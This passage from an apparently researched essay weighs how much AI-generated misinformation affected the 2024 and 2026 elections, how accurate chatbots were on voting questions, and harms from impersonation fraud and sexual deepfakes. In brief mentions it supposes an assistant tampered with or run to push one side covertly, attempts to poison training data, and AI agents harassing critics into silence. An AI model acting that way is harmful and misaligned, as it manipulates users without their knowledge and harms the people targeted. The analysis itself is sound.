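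The sceptics' argument therefore applies well to campaigns that must compete for attention, but less well to an assistant that people choose to consult. But the assistant could have the larger effect only if the company running it, or someone who had tampered with it, kept pushing one side without users noticing and leaving. An accurate assistant with the same reach could spread corrections just as widely.

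Simon and Altay cite experiments in which repeating a claim no longer made it more believable if people distrusted its source or thought the information around it was generally poor. The Safety Report adds that being wrong has worse consequences in real life than in a laboratory, which should make people more careful.

A Russian operation on Twitter before the 2016 American election shows how much reach matters. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that it depended on human workers, who were expensive and slow to adapt. AI would make messages cheaper to produce and test, but it wouldn't by itself make more people read them.

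### The elections of 2024 and 2026

The 2024 American presidential election was expected to be the "first AI election" (The Fulcrum, *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats*, 2026). Simon and Altay conclude that the predicted effects didn't appear in that year's elections around the world, and that other factors mattered much more, including politicians' own willingness to lie. They had expected this result, so their test is not neutral, but other evidence supports it. According to the Safety Report, only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, and AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people shared the material widely. The 1% could be too low, because it leaves out fakes that nobody recognised.

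Campaigns used AI far more in the November 2026 midterms than in the 2024 cycle. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 amount and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple is so large partly because the implied 2024 figure is only about $60,000. For comparison, Simon and Altay put total spending in the 2024 election cycle at more than $15 billion. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) cites a Wesleyan Media Project count that found AI-generated material in more than 220 ads, most of which didn't disclose it.

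Republicans, who used these ads most, suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) treats this as a failure of the ads. The results count against predictions of a decisive effect, but Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and a national swing against Republicans could easily hide a small effect in their favour. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the ads.

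Election results also can't show whether voters came to doubt genuine footage, which most worried the experts in Walker (2026), *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. A voter who ignores every fake can still dismiss a real recording of a candidate.

### Chatbots' answers about voting

Chatbots can misinform voters even when nobody intends it. A wrong answer about a deadline can make the person who asked miss their chance to vote, even if the error never spreads. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier saw no clear route for such mistakes to spread and create a significant risk to society.

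The number of people exposed to this risk is uncertain. In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey from the same month in which 8% said they had used a chatbot for election information. The results are compatible because AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, and "AI" covers more than chatbots.

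Tests of accuracy also give different results. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, which found that most kinds of answers about voting were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

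As a rough estimate, if everyone in AP-NORC's 21% asked one question about voting logistics and 14% of the answers were wrong, about 3% of adults would have received a wrong answer. With Pew's 8% and Greene's error rates, the share would be about 0.4% to 0.6%. Many of these people would have found the right answer elsewhere or not been harmed by the mistake. But even 0.4% of American adults is about a million people, and the risk is easy to reduce by referring users to their election office.

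Chatbots did better with conspiracy theories. Ahmed reports that in Brennan Center tests from February to August 2026, they consistently pushed back against false claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Any attempt to plant such claims in their training data had therefore failed to make them endorse these well-known falsehoods.

### Harm to individuals

Fraud can do great harm without changing what the public believes. Del Mastro's caller and the fraudsters who targeted Arup each had to fool only one person. Low demand for misinformation doesn't protect people from fraud either, because scammers, such as those posing as kidnappers, contact victims who weren't looking for them.

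Nobody has a reliable total for losses to AI impersonation. The Safety Report says that reported incidents are rising but that systematic data on their frequency and severity are lacking. Victims may be too embarrassed to report them. Total losses to impersonation fraud don't show how much was lost to AI, since people can impersonate a bank or a relative without it. Gallup's figure for the share of scams that involved AI doesn't give AI's share of the money lost either, because losses vary enormously between scams. The evidence shows that AI-assisted fraud is a serious problem for its victims, but not how much fraud AI has added.

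Sexual deepfakes harm people even when every viewer knows they are fake. One study cited in the Safety Report estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Such images overwhelmingly target women and girls. Better detection, labels and media literacy do little for these victims, because the humiliation doesn't depend on anyone being deceived. Preventing people from making the images, and removing them quickly, would help more.

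Attacks on individuals can also damage public knowledge indirectly. The Safety Report notes that people use fake sexual or criminal scenes to push their targets out of politics and journalism, and Schroeder and colleagues worry that groups of AI agents could harass critics until they withdraw. If a reporter gives up an investigation because of such attacks, the public loses what she would have found, even if nobody believed the fakes.
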